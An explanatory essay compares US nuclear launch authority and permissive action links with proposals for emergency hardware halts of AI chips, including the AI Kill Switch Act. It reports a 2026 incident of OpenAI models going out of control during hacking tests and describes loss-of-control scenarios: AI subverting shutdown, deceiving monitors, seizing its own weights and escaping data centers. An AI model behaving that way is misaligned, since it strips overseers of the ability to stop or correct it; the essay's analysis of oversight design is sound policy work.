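# Nuclear launch authority and permissive action links as models for emergency halts of AI hardware

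## What nuclear command does and what an AI hardware halt would do

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, equipment and procedures that a government uses to decide whether to use its nuclear weapons and to keep anyone else from using them. In the United States, only the president may order their use, and may do so without anyone else's consent, a rule called sole authority. American nuclear weapons can carry a permissive action link, or PAL, a lock that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

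Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence borrow from the nuclear command system. They concern AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialized for training and running AI models. A hardware halt is an emergency stop of the accelerators themselves, rather than of one model or online service. The halt authority is the person or body entitled to order it.

### From warning to launch

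The American nuclear command network has more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes its main purpose as preserving the president's authority over the nuclear forces even when an attack has damaged the network. Planners built it around the scenario of a surprise missile attack.

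Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines soon after launch, and ground stations pass the data to warning teams and the Pentagon. As a safeguard, the assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, a practice that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls dual phenomenology. A fault in one type of sensor should then show up as a disagreement between the two. But according to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, the radars may not detect a missile until about ten minutes into its flight, and a president under pressure could decide before the radar data arrives.

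Officers meanwhile bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference, and finally the president. The safeguard at this stage is advice. The head of Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear operations, briefs the president on the options, and the secretary of defense and other advisers may argue against them, but none of these officials has a veto. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reported that in some exercises and real incidents no adviser joined in time, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

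The president makes the decision. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase containing a book of prepared strike options that military lawyers have already reviewed. That review is also a safeguard, but it happens long before anyone knows the circumstances. Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to think, after subtracting the time taken by the mechanical steps.

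The command center then authenticates the president by checking a code that the president reads from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". This code confirms the president's identity but doesn't unlock anything. The center then writes an emergency action message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and unlock codes. Blair notes that the Pentagon war room and its alternates hold all the codes in that message, so the president cannot bypass them and send a valid order straight to a missile crew.

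Crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the launch message. Each land-based missile crew has two officers, who turn their keys together. This follows the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorized people to be present or act together for a sensitive step. Five such crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch needs "votes" from two of them, so one rogue crew can't launch alone and three reluctant crews can't prevent a launch.

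The unlock codes in the message are the last barrier, and the crew cannot fire its missile without them. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, lists the externally transmitted codes for missiles and bombers separately from PALs, so not all unlock codes are PAL codes. Both are meant to prevent someone who has a weapon from using it without the right code.

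Knight-Boyle writes that land-based missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles could launch after about 15. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles in flight. Strategic Command could try to send a termination order before launch, but Blair thinks it would almost certainly arrive too late. If the president starts the process when there has been no warning of an attack, the steps are much the same, but the officers who receive the order have more time to ask why.

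### The chips, and the emergency

An AI system depends on data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest of these to govern. Data, algorithms and trained models are files, which are easy to copy, while AI accelerator chips are physical objects. A handful of companies dominate key steps in making the chips, and the most capable models need thousands of them in large data centers that use a lot of electricity. Developers need the chips to train a model and to run it, often in many copies at once, so stopping the chips would interrupt both.

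Controlling hardware gives only partial control over AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that some specialized systems need far less compute than the leading general models, and that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year. A model that needs a data center today may therefore need much less compute later.

A halt is meant for an emergency in which an AI system acts outside its operators' control. A limited case has already occurred. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model had together caused a cyber incident while the company was testing their hacking abilities, PYMNTS reported in *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The models had gone out of control and broken into a major repository of computer code, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*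 (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu.

Two days after the announcement, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded by introducing the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which an AI system, outside of testing, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Its examples include a system that subverts a shutdown mechanism and one that gains unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A system with its own weights could in principle copy itself elsewhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives an example of such an emergency, in which an AI with goals its developers never intended escapes from their computers and tries to gain power.

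How much a hardware halt could do depends on where the AI is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as technically fairly simple while the AI remains in data centers, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, likewise expect the strongest demand for a power shutdown in a middle range of cases, where a moderately dangerous system runs on hardware the authorities can identify. A hardware halt seems to fit the same range, because it is useful in the hours or days before an AI gets out of the data centers and works poorly afterwards.

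### Three ways to stop

Emergency shutdown systems are ordinary equipment in refineries and chemical plants (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026, *AI Kill Switches*), and engineers could place one at any layer of an AI system, from the chips upward. A government has three main ways to do this, and people who write about "kill switches" often fail to distinguish them.

One option is a government order to a company. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security could order a large AI developer to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down, and the company would have to maintain the technical means to comply. This requires no new chips. But the government must be able to find and compel the company, and people there must receive the order, obey it and still control the machines. The order also applies to a model or service, so it is not a hardware halt.

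An AI hardware halt would send the chips an off signal, an authenticated message that makes a working accelerator stop, whatever its owner wants. This is still mostly a proposal. Nvidia says in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors have no kill switches and should not have any. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that no signal can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and off the internet.

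Petrie proposes reversing the arrangement, so that the chip needs regular permission to keep running. This permission is a chip license, a signed authorization that expires and that an accelerator needs in order to work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides such a scheme into the license, a meter that tracks how much work the chip has done, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when it has no valid license. In Petrie's version, many small circuits on each chip keep their own count. The count is zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid license arrives, and falls by one with each permitted operation. At zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip that it controls. The authority stops the chip by declining to sign the next license.

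License expiry works on a hidden chip, but an off signal does not. Expiry is also slower, because a chip can keep computing until it uses up its remaining allowance. If the authority's office is destroyed or its network fails, every licensed chip eventually stops, even if there is no emergency, whereas chips that rely on an off signal keep running if the signal is lost.

Colgan and colleagues call cutting the electricity to data centers a weak backstop at best, partly because American officials could not do it quickly within the law and partly because the centers have their own backup power.

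### Always, never and civilian control

Choosing between these failures is an old problem in nuclear command. The Department of Defense requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and never detonate for any other reason. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem (Narang 2019, *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*). As part of the "never" requirement, the department limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions, before the enabling and arming signals arrive, to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.

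It is a dilemma because a measure that helps with one demand often hurts the other. A lock that needs a code from Washington will stop a rogue officer, but it will also stop a loyal one if an attack on Washington keeps the code from getting through. One remedy is pre-delegation, which gives a subordinate permission in advance to act under stated conditions if leaders cannot decide in time. But Feaver and Geers observe in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that an officer with that permission must have everything needed to issue a valid order, and could therefore make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone further down the chain of command.

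Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third demand, which makes the problem a "trilemma". Political leaders wanted tighter civilian control over nuclear weapons than over any others. This demand differs from "never" because a general who fires under pre-delegated authority may act lawfully but still make a decision that civilians would have made differently. Civilians might, for instance, have accepted a military loss to keep the war from growing.

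All three demands have counterparts in a hardware halt. It must always work when needed, never happen otherwise, and stay under legitimate control. The third demand is for "legitimate" rather than "civilian" control because misuse by generals is less of a worry than misuse by a company, a government or a thief with the signing keys. A failed halt is one that was needed but was never ordered or did not take effect. A wrongful halt is one that was mistaken, forged or abusive.

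"Never" covers more for an AI hardware halt than for a nuclear launch, because the definition of a wrongful halt includes one authorized by mistake. If a president orders a launch because of a false alarm, the codes match and the launch counts as authorized. Knight-Boyle considers the American system strong against accidental and unauthorized use, but finds that only human judgment guards against a mistaken or illegal launch.

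Unlike a launched missile, which cannot be recalled, a halted chip can be restarted. A wrongful halt could still be very damaging. Sastry and colleagues warn that malicious people, or even a misaligned AI, might use a remote disabling mechanism to attack computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses and in some cases endangering lives. But the irreversible error may well be a failed halt, if the AI uses the time to copy itself out of reach. The great fear with nuclear weapons is a wrongful launch, so a designer who copies nuclear locks without noticing this difference could end up guarding against the wrong error. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which argues for building an "Off Switch" for AI, concedes that the idea has no perfect historical analogy.

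### How the comparison entered AI policy

PALs came into the discussion in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues cited them as a precedent for controlling the start of risky training runs, rather than for an emergency stop. They suggested that several parties might share control over a metaphorical "start switch". Regulators, auditors or an international body would hold digital votes and vetoes, and the chips would begin a large job only after all the parties had signed it cryptographically. The paper described PALs as systems that need multiple authorized people to unlock a weapon. It called the shared switch speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances.

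The paper's description of PALs is slightly inaccurate, because a PAL is a code lock and the requirement for several people is a separate rule. More important for a halt, the proposal concerns approval to start. If one party whose approval is required is asleep, unreachable or opposed, the training run does not begin, which is the cautious result. If an order to stop needed the same approval, that same party would leave a dangerous system running. The paper also describes an expiring chip license, which is closer to a hardware halt, but does not compare it to nuclear controls.

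By late 2026 the basic questions about stopping AI were still open. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. For a hardware halt, it makes sense to begin with who may give the order, because the chips have to verify that party's signature. The designer must then decide what the lock does by default when no message arrives, and how many people must agree to an action. The agreement rule could be a quorum, in which any k of n key holders must sign before the action takes effect. Because collecting signatures takes time, the designer must also decide how fast the order has to come and whether anyone may act on permission given in advance. Finally, the designer must decide who can reverse a mistaken order.

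## Who may order a nuclear launch

The historian Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, traces the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons to President Harry Truman's order of August 1945, which stopped the atomic bombing of Japan by reserving any further use of the bomb to him. Officials now give different reasons for the rule and have a different emergency in mind. Most arguments about it depend on whether the United States would be retaliating against a nuclear attack or using nuclear weapons before an enemy has (first use).

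### How one person came to decide

Truman did not personally issue the order to bomb Hiroshima. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive that General Carl Spaatz received in late July 1945. It ordered his bombers to attack one of four cities when the weather allowed, after about August 3, and to drop more bombs as soon as they were ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference", Knight-Boyle notes. Wellerstein's later research suggests that the second bomb, on Nagasaki, surprised Truman, according to a book review published by the Society for U.S. Intellectual History.

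On August 10, the day after Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. The army chief of staff, George Marshall, wrote back by hand that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". Japan had offered to surrender that morning, which probably explains some of the timing. But according to the diary of the commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, Truman also told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

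Under the July directive, the bombing would continue unless someone intervened, but this order of August 10 required Truman's approval to resume it. Truman needed nobody's consent to make the change. In this respect, the 1945 order is a closer precedent for an emergency halt than the launch procedure that later developed from it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved atomic weapons from the Army to a civilian commission, whose five members the president appointed. In November 1950, Truman declared that, by law, only the president could authorize the use of the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein reads the act more narrowly, as giving the president the power to transfer weapons from the commission to the military without specifying who could order their use.

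The gap mattered little while the commission kept the bombs. The weapons had no locks yet, so anyone who had a bomb could detonate it, and custody was the main safeguard. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal raised the question of military custody. Truman replied that he did not propose "to have some dashing lieutenant colonel decide" when to drop a bomb.

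Two months later the National Security Council put the rule in writing in a policy paper, NSC-30. The paper left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the president, "when he considers such decision to be required", and did not name anyone he had to consult.

The United States once shared the decision to use atomic weapons with a foreign government. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, it and Britain promised not to use them against anyone else without each other's consent. That promise lapsed with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. When Prime Minister Clement Attlee traveled to Washington in 1950, worried that the bomb might be used in Korea, Truman refused to promise consultation in writing and said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Later understandings with allies all let the president forgo consultation in some circumstances. In NATO's 1962 guidelines, for instance, the United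 States and Britain undertook to consult the other members "if time permits".

Truman reserved the decision to the president to keep generals from using the bomb too readily. During the Cold War, officials came to defend the same rule as a way to respond quickly, since a single person could order retaliation before Soviet missiles landed. The Department of Defense again called the president "the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment" in a 2024 report to Congress on its nuclear employment guidance.

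The legal basis for the president's authority to order a nuclear launch is not fully settled. The Congressional Research Service considers the authority inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Wellerstein points out that no statute lays down a procedure for using nuclear weapons, and thinks the constitutional arguments appeared afterwards to justify what presidents were already doing. President John F. Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have the decision, and that "History had given him this power." A president could therefore adopt new procedures without Congress, but the next president could drop them just as easily.

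### What the president must do and may skip

To order a launch today, the president only has to give the order to a command center and prove his identity with the code on the "biscuit". He may consult allies and advisers or ignore them. He is also not limited to the book of prepared strike options. He may wait, or ask Strategic Command for a new plan, which would still go through a shortened legal review. According to Knight-Boyle, planners could prepare a small strike fairly quickly during a crisis but would not have time to design one with hundreds of weapons.

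The president's main advisers on a launch are the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command. General Mark Milley, then the chairman, wrote in a September 2021 memorandum to Congress that the chairman belonged to the "chain of communication" but was not in the "chain of command" for a launch. The chairman would join a "decision conference" to help authenticate the order and ensure that the president was "fully informed". The Pentagon's command center runs this conference and then transmits the order to the crews.

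The secretary of defense has an advisory role in a nuclear launch, and a determined president could bypass it, as William Perry, a former secretary, has confirmed. Many people believe that the secretary has to pass the order on and could stop it by refusing. Wellerstein traces this belief to laws of 1958 and 1986, which describe a chain of command that normally runs through the secretary. But the 1986 law lets the president direct otherwise.

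In *Pressing the Button*, Lewis and Tertrais (2019) distinguish the legal authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them. The president has the authority but cannot fire a missile. That takes a crew, which can fire once it has the codes but has no right to do so on its own. Two-person crews divide the ability among more people without giving anyone a say in whether the president has made a good decision.

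The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes cases where the military wakes up the president from cases where the president wakes up the military. In the first, an attack appears to be under way and the president must decide whether to retaliate. In the second, the president is considering first use. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called him about first use, he would have asked his own operations center what was happening, then checked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. If the answer was unclear, Kehler thought, he should ask the president for more information rather than refuse. Such questions can slow a first strike, but a president who answers them and insists faces no formal obstacle.

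### The duty to refuse an illegal order

American military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. The law of armed conflict determines whether an order for a nuclear strike is lawful. The strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military purpose. An officer who mistakes a lawful order for an unlawful one and disobeys it in wartime faces a maximum penalty of death.

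In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held the first congressional hearing on launch authority since 1976. Asked what would happen if a president ignored a military lawyer's advice that a launch order was illegal, Kehler replied that this would present a "very interesting constitutional situation". *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (Singh, 2018) takes his answer as a sign of how unclear the outcome would be. The president could also dismiss an officer who tried to block the order.

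Officers describe the duty differently depending on where they served. Kehler thinks it implausible that senior commanders would simply carry out an illegal order, though he concedes it is possible in theory. Blair, who was a missile launch officer from 1972 to 1974, said in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that the experience had taught him there was "really no latitude to question an order". Both may be right, because a crew in an underground bunker does not know why an order has come. Feaver told the Senate that subordinates presume an order is legal if it arrives through the proper channels. Only the senior officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command would know enough to object.

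There may be little legal ground for objecting to a launch order. Military lawyers have already reviewed the prepared options, and Wellerstein notes that respect for the law of armed conflict has not kept the United States from drawing up nuclear war plans of many sizes. The legal test is also easier to pass during a war. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, told Knight-Boyle that he would consider a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians but saved 170 million Americans proportionate if the president could show that it would have that effect. Weaver worries little about a president who orders a strike on an ordinary day, but sees much less protection against one who behaves erratically during a war.

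The Congressional Research Service expects that legal doubts about a launch order would usually lead to more consultation and a revised order, and less often to a refusal. This process is a useful check on a careless president, but it would do little to stop one who has made up his mind.

Officials have sometimes tried to add a check on the president. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Richard Nixon's behavior, told military officers to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Milley gave officers similar advice near the end of Donald Trump's first term. But neither Schlesinger nor Milley could have countermanded the president, and Knight-Boyle points out that the officers would not have had to follow either man's instructions. Milley's memorandum placed the chairman outside the chain of command.

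A reliable military veto would create a different problem, because a general would then have the final decision. At the 2017 hearing, Senator Edward Markey rejected the idea of trusting generals to check the president. Wellerstein asks people who think the present system is safe because officers would refuse a bad order why that veto shouldn't be made formal. The law could name who holds the veto if the country wants someone to have it, and otherwise nobody should count on it.

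### The arguments for and against one decider

The most common argument for sole authority is speed, which matters mainly for retaliation. With missiles minutes away, a president who had to find a second official might lose the chance to respond before they landed. Even then, a response before impact is not essential. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that American forces could survive a first attack and still strike back. First use rarely involves such a deadline. The main exception is preemption, a strike meant to stop an attack that seems about to begin.

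Supporters also argue that sole authority makes deterrence more credible. If a launch needed two people to agree, an enemy might hope to prevent it by killing one of them, or might expect them to argue until it was too late. Wellerstein takes this argument seriously, but notes that the United States accepted coded locks and two-person crews even though they also complicate a launch. He suggests that a shared system could let one person decide in circumstances defined in advance, so that an enemy would gain nothing by killing the other.

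Some defenders of sole launch authority think such a grave decision should be made by one person who is clearly responsible for it. Wellerstein compares this to Plato's claim that a ship must have a single captain, which Plato extended into an argument for dictatorship. States have found other workable ways to govern themselves. Civilian control, Truman's original reason for sole authority, requires only that civilians make the decision, so more than one could share it.

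The argument against sole authority begins with presidents' fallibility. Nixon drank heavily near the end of his presidency, and Reagan was diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease five years after leaving office. Wellerstein nevertheless dislikes the familiar scenario of a president who suddenly goes mad, because it makes the problem look too easy to spot. He worries more about a president who makes a bad decision in a crisis, perhaps encouraged by aggressive advisers. In that scenario, officers dislike the order but feel obliged to carry it out.

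Blair argues that the launch procedure concentrates authority and emphasizes speed so strongly that a president might "railroad" commanders into a first strike without apparent cause. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* likewise criticizes the procedures for favoring speed over consultation and calls them the product of a different era. This is the critics' strongest point, because a president could also use a procedure designed for retaliation to strike first.

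The war in Iran made the debate more urgent in 2026. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape' in Iran* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argued that the war should alert military and civilian leaders to the danger of a president whose psychological traits could lead to unwise use of nuclear weapons. *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that by November more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

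Public opinion gives reformers only partial support. In a poll that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs published in 2023, 61 percent of Americans said they were "somewhat" or "very" uncomfortable with leaving the launch decision to the president alone. The figure does not show which replacement people would prefer, and those who are uneasy about the rule may still support using the weapons. Singh cites an experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino in which most Americans supported a hypothetical nuclear strike that killed 100,000 civilians in an Iranian city, when the alternative was a ground war that would kill many American soldiers. A president who expected that reaction might not fear impeachment much.

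### Requiring Congress to authorize first use

The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (S. 192) would bar federal spending on a first-use nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike. Senator Markey introduced the bill with six other senators on January 22, 2025. Representative Ted Lieu, who later introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored the House version, H.R. 669.

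The bill leaves retaliation to the president, but it defines first use broadly, as any nuclear attack the president orders before the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have both confirmed to him that there "has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. If an attack killed one of the two officials, a retaliatory strike would technically count as first use. The bill also does not specify whether missiles still in the air count as a strike. A designer who wants to exempt emergencies from a consent rule has to decide who certifies the emergency and what happens when that person cannot be reached.

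The constitutional objection is that Congress may decide which weapons to buy but may not tell the commander in chief how to use them. Singh finds support for this in the drafting of the Constitution. Under the earlier Articles of Confederation, Congress had the power to make rules for the armed forces and the power of "directing their operations". The framers of the Constitution gave Congress only the first power, which suggests that they meant the president to have the second.

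Other scholars reply that Congress has complete power over the military, and that the president's command covers only what Congress has not already regulated. The bill's sponsors rely on Congress's power to declare war, arguing that a nuclear first strike would be a major act of war and that one person should not make that decision. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) also defends the constitutionality of legislation in this field, but argues for a statute governing how the decision is made. The Congressional Research Service found no clear answer in a 2017 memorandum on whether Congress can limit the use of weapons the country already has. Courts have often declined to settle disputes over war powers, so a president and Congress might have to settle this one between themselves during a crisis.

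The delay could last for days, or forever if one chamber voted yes and the other no. A public debate would also warn the enemy, who might attack before the debate ended. Wellerstein thinks that even asking for authorization could set off an international crisis. He doubts that supporters of such bills expect Congress ever to authorize first use. If it never did, the bills would in practice ban first use.

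For supporters, though, the delay is part of the purpose, because if nobody has used a nuclear weapon, a failure to agree means that nobody does. A more serious difficulty is deterring attacks with other weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq that the United States might answer chemical or biological weapons with nuclear ones. Under S. 192, a president could not credibly make that threat unless Congress had openly authorized it beforehand. Allies who depend on American nuclear protection would also want to know whether it still covered them against a devastating non-nuclear attack. People who think the United States should never make such threats will not object to losing that option, so the dispute is more about nuclear strategy than about who decides.

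S. 192 has poor prospects. The Senate referred it to the Foreign Relations Committee on the day Markey introduced it. Dumbacher finds that few members of Congress have signed on to first-strike legislation and thinks it is unlikely to advance. The 2017 version attracted 81 co-sponsors in the House and 13 in the Senate, but neither chamber voted on it. A milder proposal on the Congressional Research Service's list, H.R. 8902, would direct the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if Congress had not declared war. Members could then object, but the bill would not require anyone's consent.

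### Requiring cabinet officers to concur

The legal scholar Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts propose involving two cabinet members instead. The secretary of defense would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Neither requirement would apply while the country was under attack. A bill that Representative Scott Peters introduced in May 2025, H.R. 3564, would have the secretary of defense certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal.

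Knight-Boyle objects that this would in practice give unelected officials a veto over the commander in chief. Singh, who favors the Betts and Waxman plan, answers that the officials would not be judging whether the strike was wise. An attorney general could certify an order as legal while thinking it a terrible idea. This makes the plan easier to defend under the Constitution, but it also means the plan would stop only illegal first strikes, not lawful but foolish ones.

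The added delay could be short, because both officials should be easy to reach by secure communications. Singh thinks the delay would matter only for preemption. Knight-Boyle is less confident, because officials would first have to agree on whether the country was already "under attack", and an argument could slow retaliation too. For example, it is unclear how the rule would treat a warning that only one type of sensor had confirmed.

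If an official refused, the president could back down or dismiss the official and find another. Singh compares this to October 1973, when Nixon wanted to remove the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and resigned, and the next official in line carried out the order. The episode badly damaged Nixon's presidency. Singh argues that the prospect of a similar crisis would discourage a president from ordering an unjustified strike, and that a political crisis would be infinitely preferable to a nuclear massacre.

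This reply works best when the president has time to worry about the political cost. A president who anticipated trouble could also appoint loyal people to both offices from the start. Singh answers that the Senate should examine nominees more carefully, but the safeguard would then depend on the quality of the Senate's scrutiny. If the requirement were imposed by executive order instead of statute, a president could cancel it.

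### Giving someone else a real vote

A stronger version would give another person a say in whether to strike. Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter of the Union of Concerned Scientists proposed that a launch should also need the consent of the first two officials in the presidential line of succession, usually the vice president and the House speaker. If the president could not reach them within a reasonable time, the president could decide alone.

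Unlike cabinet officers, both of these people hold elected office and the president cannot dismiss them. This resolves the complaint about unelected officials and makes it harder to replace someone who refuses. The main constitutional objection remains, because a true veto divides command of the armed forces more clearly than a legal certificate does.

Knight-Boyle's practical objection is that a second person might be dead, unreachable or opposed when the country needed to respond to an attack. The fallback to sole authority is meant for the first two cases, although someone would still have to judge how long it was reasonable to wait. Disagreement is harder to provide for. If the vice president refuses to approve retaliation, the rule has worked as written and the United States does not respond. A rule limited to first use would avoid this outcome, since a refusal would leave the country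 in the same position as before the president called. Knight-Boyle still concludes that sole authority may be the best available arrangement for as long as nuclear weapons exist. The case for that view is much stronger for retaliation than for first use.

Israel appears to require both the prime minister and the defense minister to agree to any nuclear use, according to evidence Wellerstein cites. Israeli prime ministers have often served as their own defense ministers, and in that case another minister takes the second role.

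Without such a provision, a rule requiring two officials to act together can amount to sole authority, as in Wellerstein's account of China. A launch there is thought to require the heads of two committees, but the same person heads both. Outsiders know little about the details. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* cites a 2004 Chinese military text suggesting that the authority belongs to the Central Military Commission, or perhaps to its chair alone.

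Lewis and Tertrais compared all nine nuclear-armed states and found no evidence that adversaries consider collective launch authority less credible than sole authority. This weakens the claim that deterrence requires sole authority, although the sample is small and none of these systems has been tested in a nuclear war.

Lewis and Tertrais recommend consultation without a veto. Congress could require the president, when time and circumstances permit, to consult the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs before using nuclear weapons, and especially before using them first. This would largely avoid the constitutional argument over vetoes and would add only the time needed for a conversation. It would help a president who was badly informed or acting in haste, but it would not stop one who had heard the advice and rejected it.

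## Who would order an AI hardware halt

The most concrete American proposal for an emergency AI stop is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). It would require a cabinet officer to consult colleagues but not to get their consent, much as Lewis and Tertrais recommend for a president considering nuclear weapons. The bill would not create a hardware halt, but a law that gave someone the power to stop chips would have to settle most of the same questions.

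### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Under a bipartisan bill, the secretary of homeland security would decide whether to order a halt. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but could go ahead even if both objected. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill gives the president no role, but presidents appoint the secretary and can dismiss one, so they would have plenty of influence over whether a halt was ordered.

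The bill covers only large commercial developers. The computing power used to develop a company's AI system must be worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. CISA would update these definitions annually.

The secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down would count, and so would a system hiding a capability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it. Unintended conduct would count if it killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. The last category is loss of control, which includes a system changing its own safety restrictions without permission. Only the category for unintended conduct requires harm, so the secretary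 could act against a system that had deceived its monitors even if it had not hurt anyone.

The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could stop short of a full shutdown and require the company to suspend only particular accounts. CISA would also have to consider requiring companies to build finer controls that could slow a model down, reduce its compute, disable one of its capabilities, or move the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

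The company would have to carry out the order, save the model's weights and activity records, warn users, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify. Within 48 hours of the order, the company could petition the secretary to reconsider, but the petition would not suspend the order. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The secretary would have to send Congress a report explaining the decision, but the bill sets no deadline for it and gives Congress no vote.

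A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That would ruin a company near the $500 million threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day, but a company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford it. The department could impose the fine only after offering a hearing, so in an emergency it might be better for the attorney general to ask a court to enforce the order. As drafted, the bill also exempts technical defects from penalties if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency might therefore escape any penalty by repairing it afterwards.

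In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends in early January. If the House doesn't, he would have to reintroduce it, but he would be in a stronger position because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18 and will control the chamber in the new Congress. The bill's sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring developers to have a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that result doesn't show whether voters want the secretary of homeland security to control it.

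### How the secretary's power compares with the president's

The bill leaves the final decision to one person, as does the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Unlike the president, the secretary must consult others and find that an incident has occurred, but nobody else has to confirm that finding. The nuclear first-use bill requires two officials to confirm an attack before the president may retaliate without Congress.

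Requiring an incident first protects companies from orders based on speculation, but an order could then come too late. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, however, the words "credible risk" appear only in the passage about which controls companies might have to build. If officials had strong evidence that a model was about to copy itself out of a data center, but it had not yet done anything on the list, the secretary would have to wait or rely on the company's cooperation. This is a serious weakness if the harm from a failed halt would be irreversible.

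The bill's graduated steps are probably its most useful idea for a hardware halt. Unlike a president choosing a smaller nuclear strike, a halt authority could slow a suspect system on fairly thin evidence, then restore it or shut it down as the facts became clearer.

A hardware control could slow accelerators, or stop those in one building and leave the rest running. It has no obvious way to disable one capability of a model or restore an earlier version, since engineers make those changes in software. If the authority suspects that an AI is trying to escape, a complete stop for a few hours may be safer than a partial one for a week, because a slowed system still has time to escape.

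Review after the fact suits a halt, but a mistaken order could stand for a week before the secretary had to answer, if the company used its full 48 hours and the secretary took all five days. The order also has no expiry date, so it would last until the secretary lifted it or a court overturned it.

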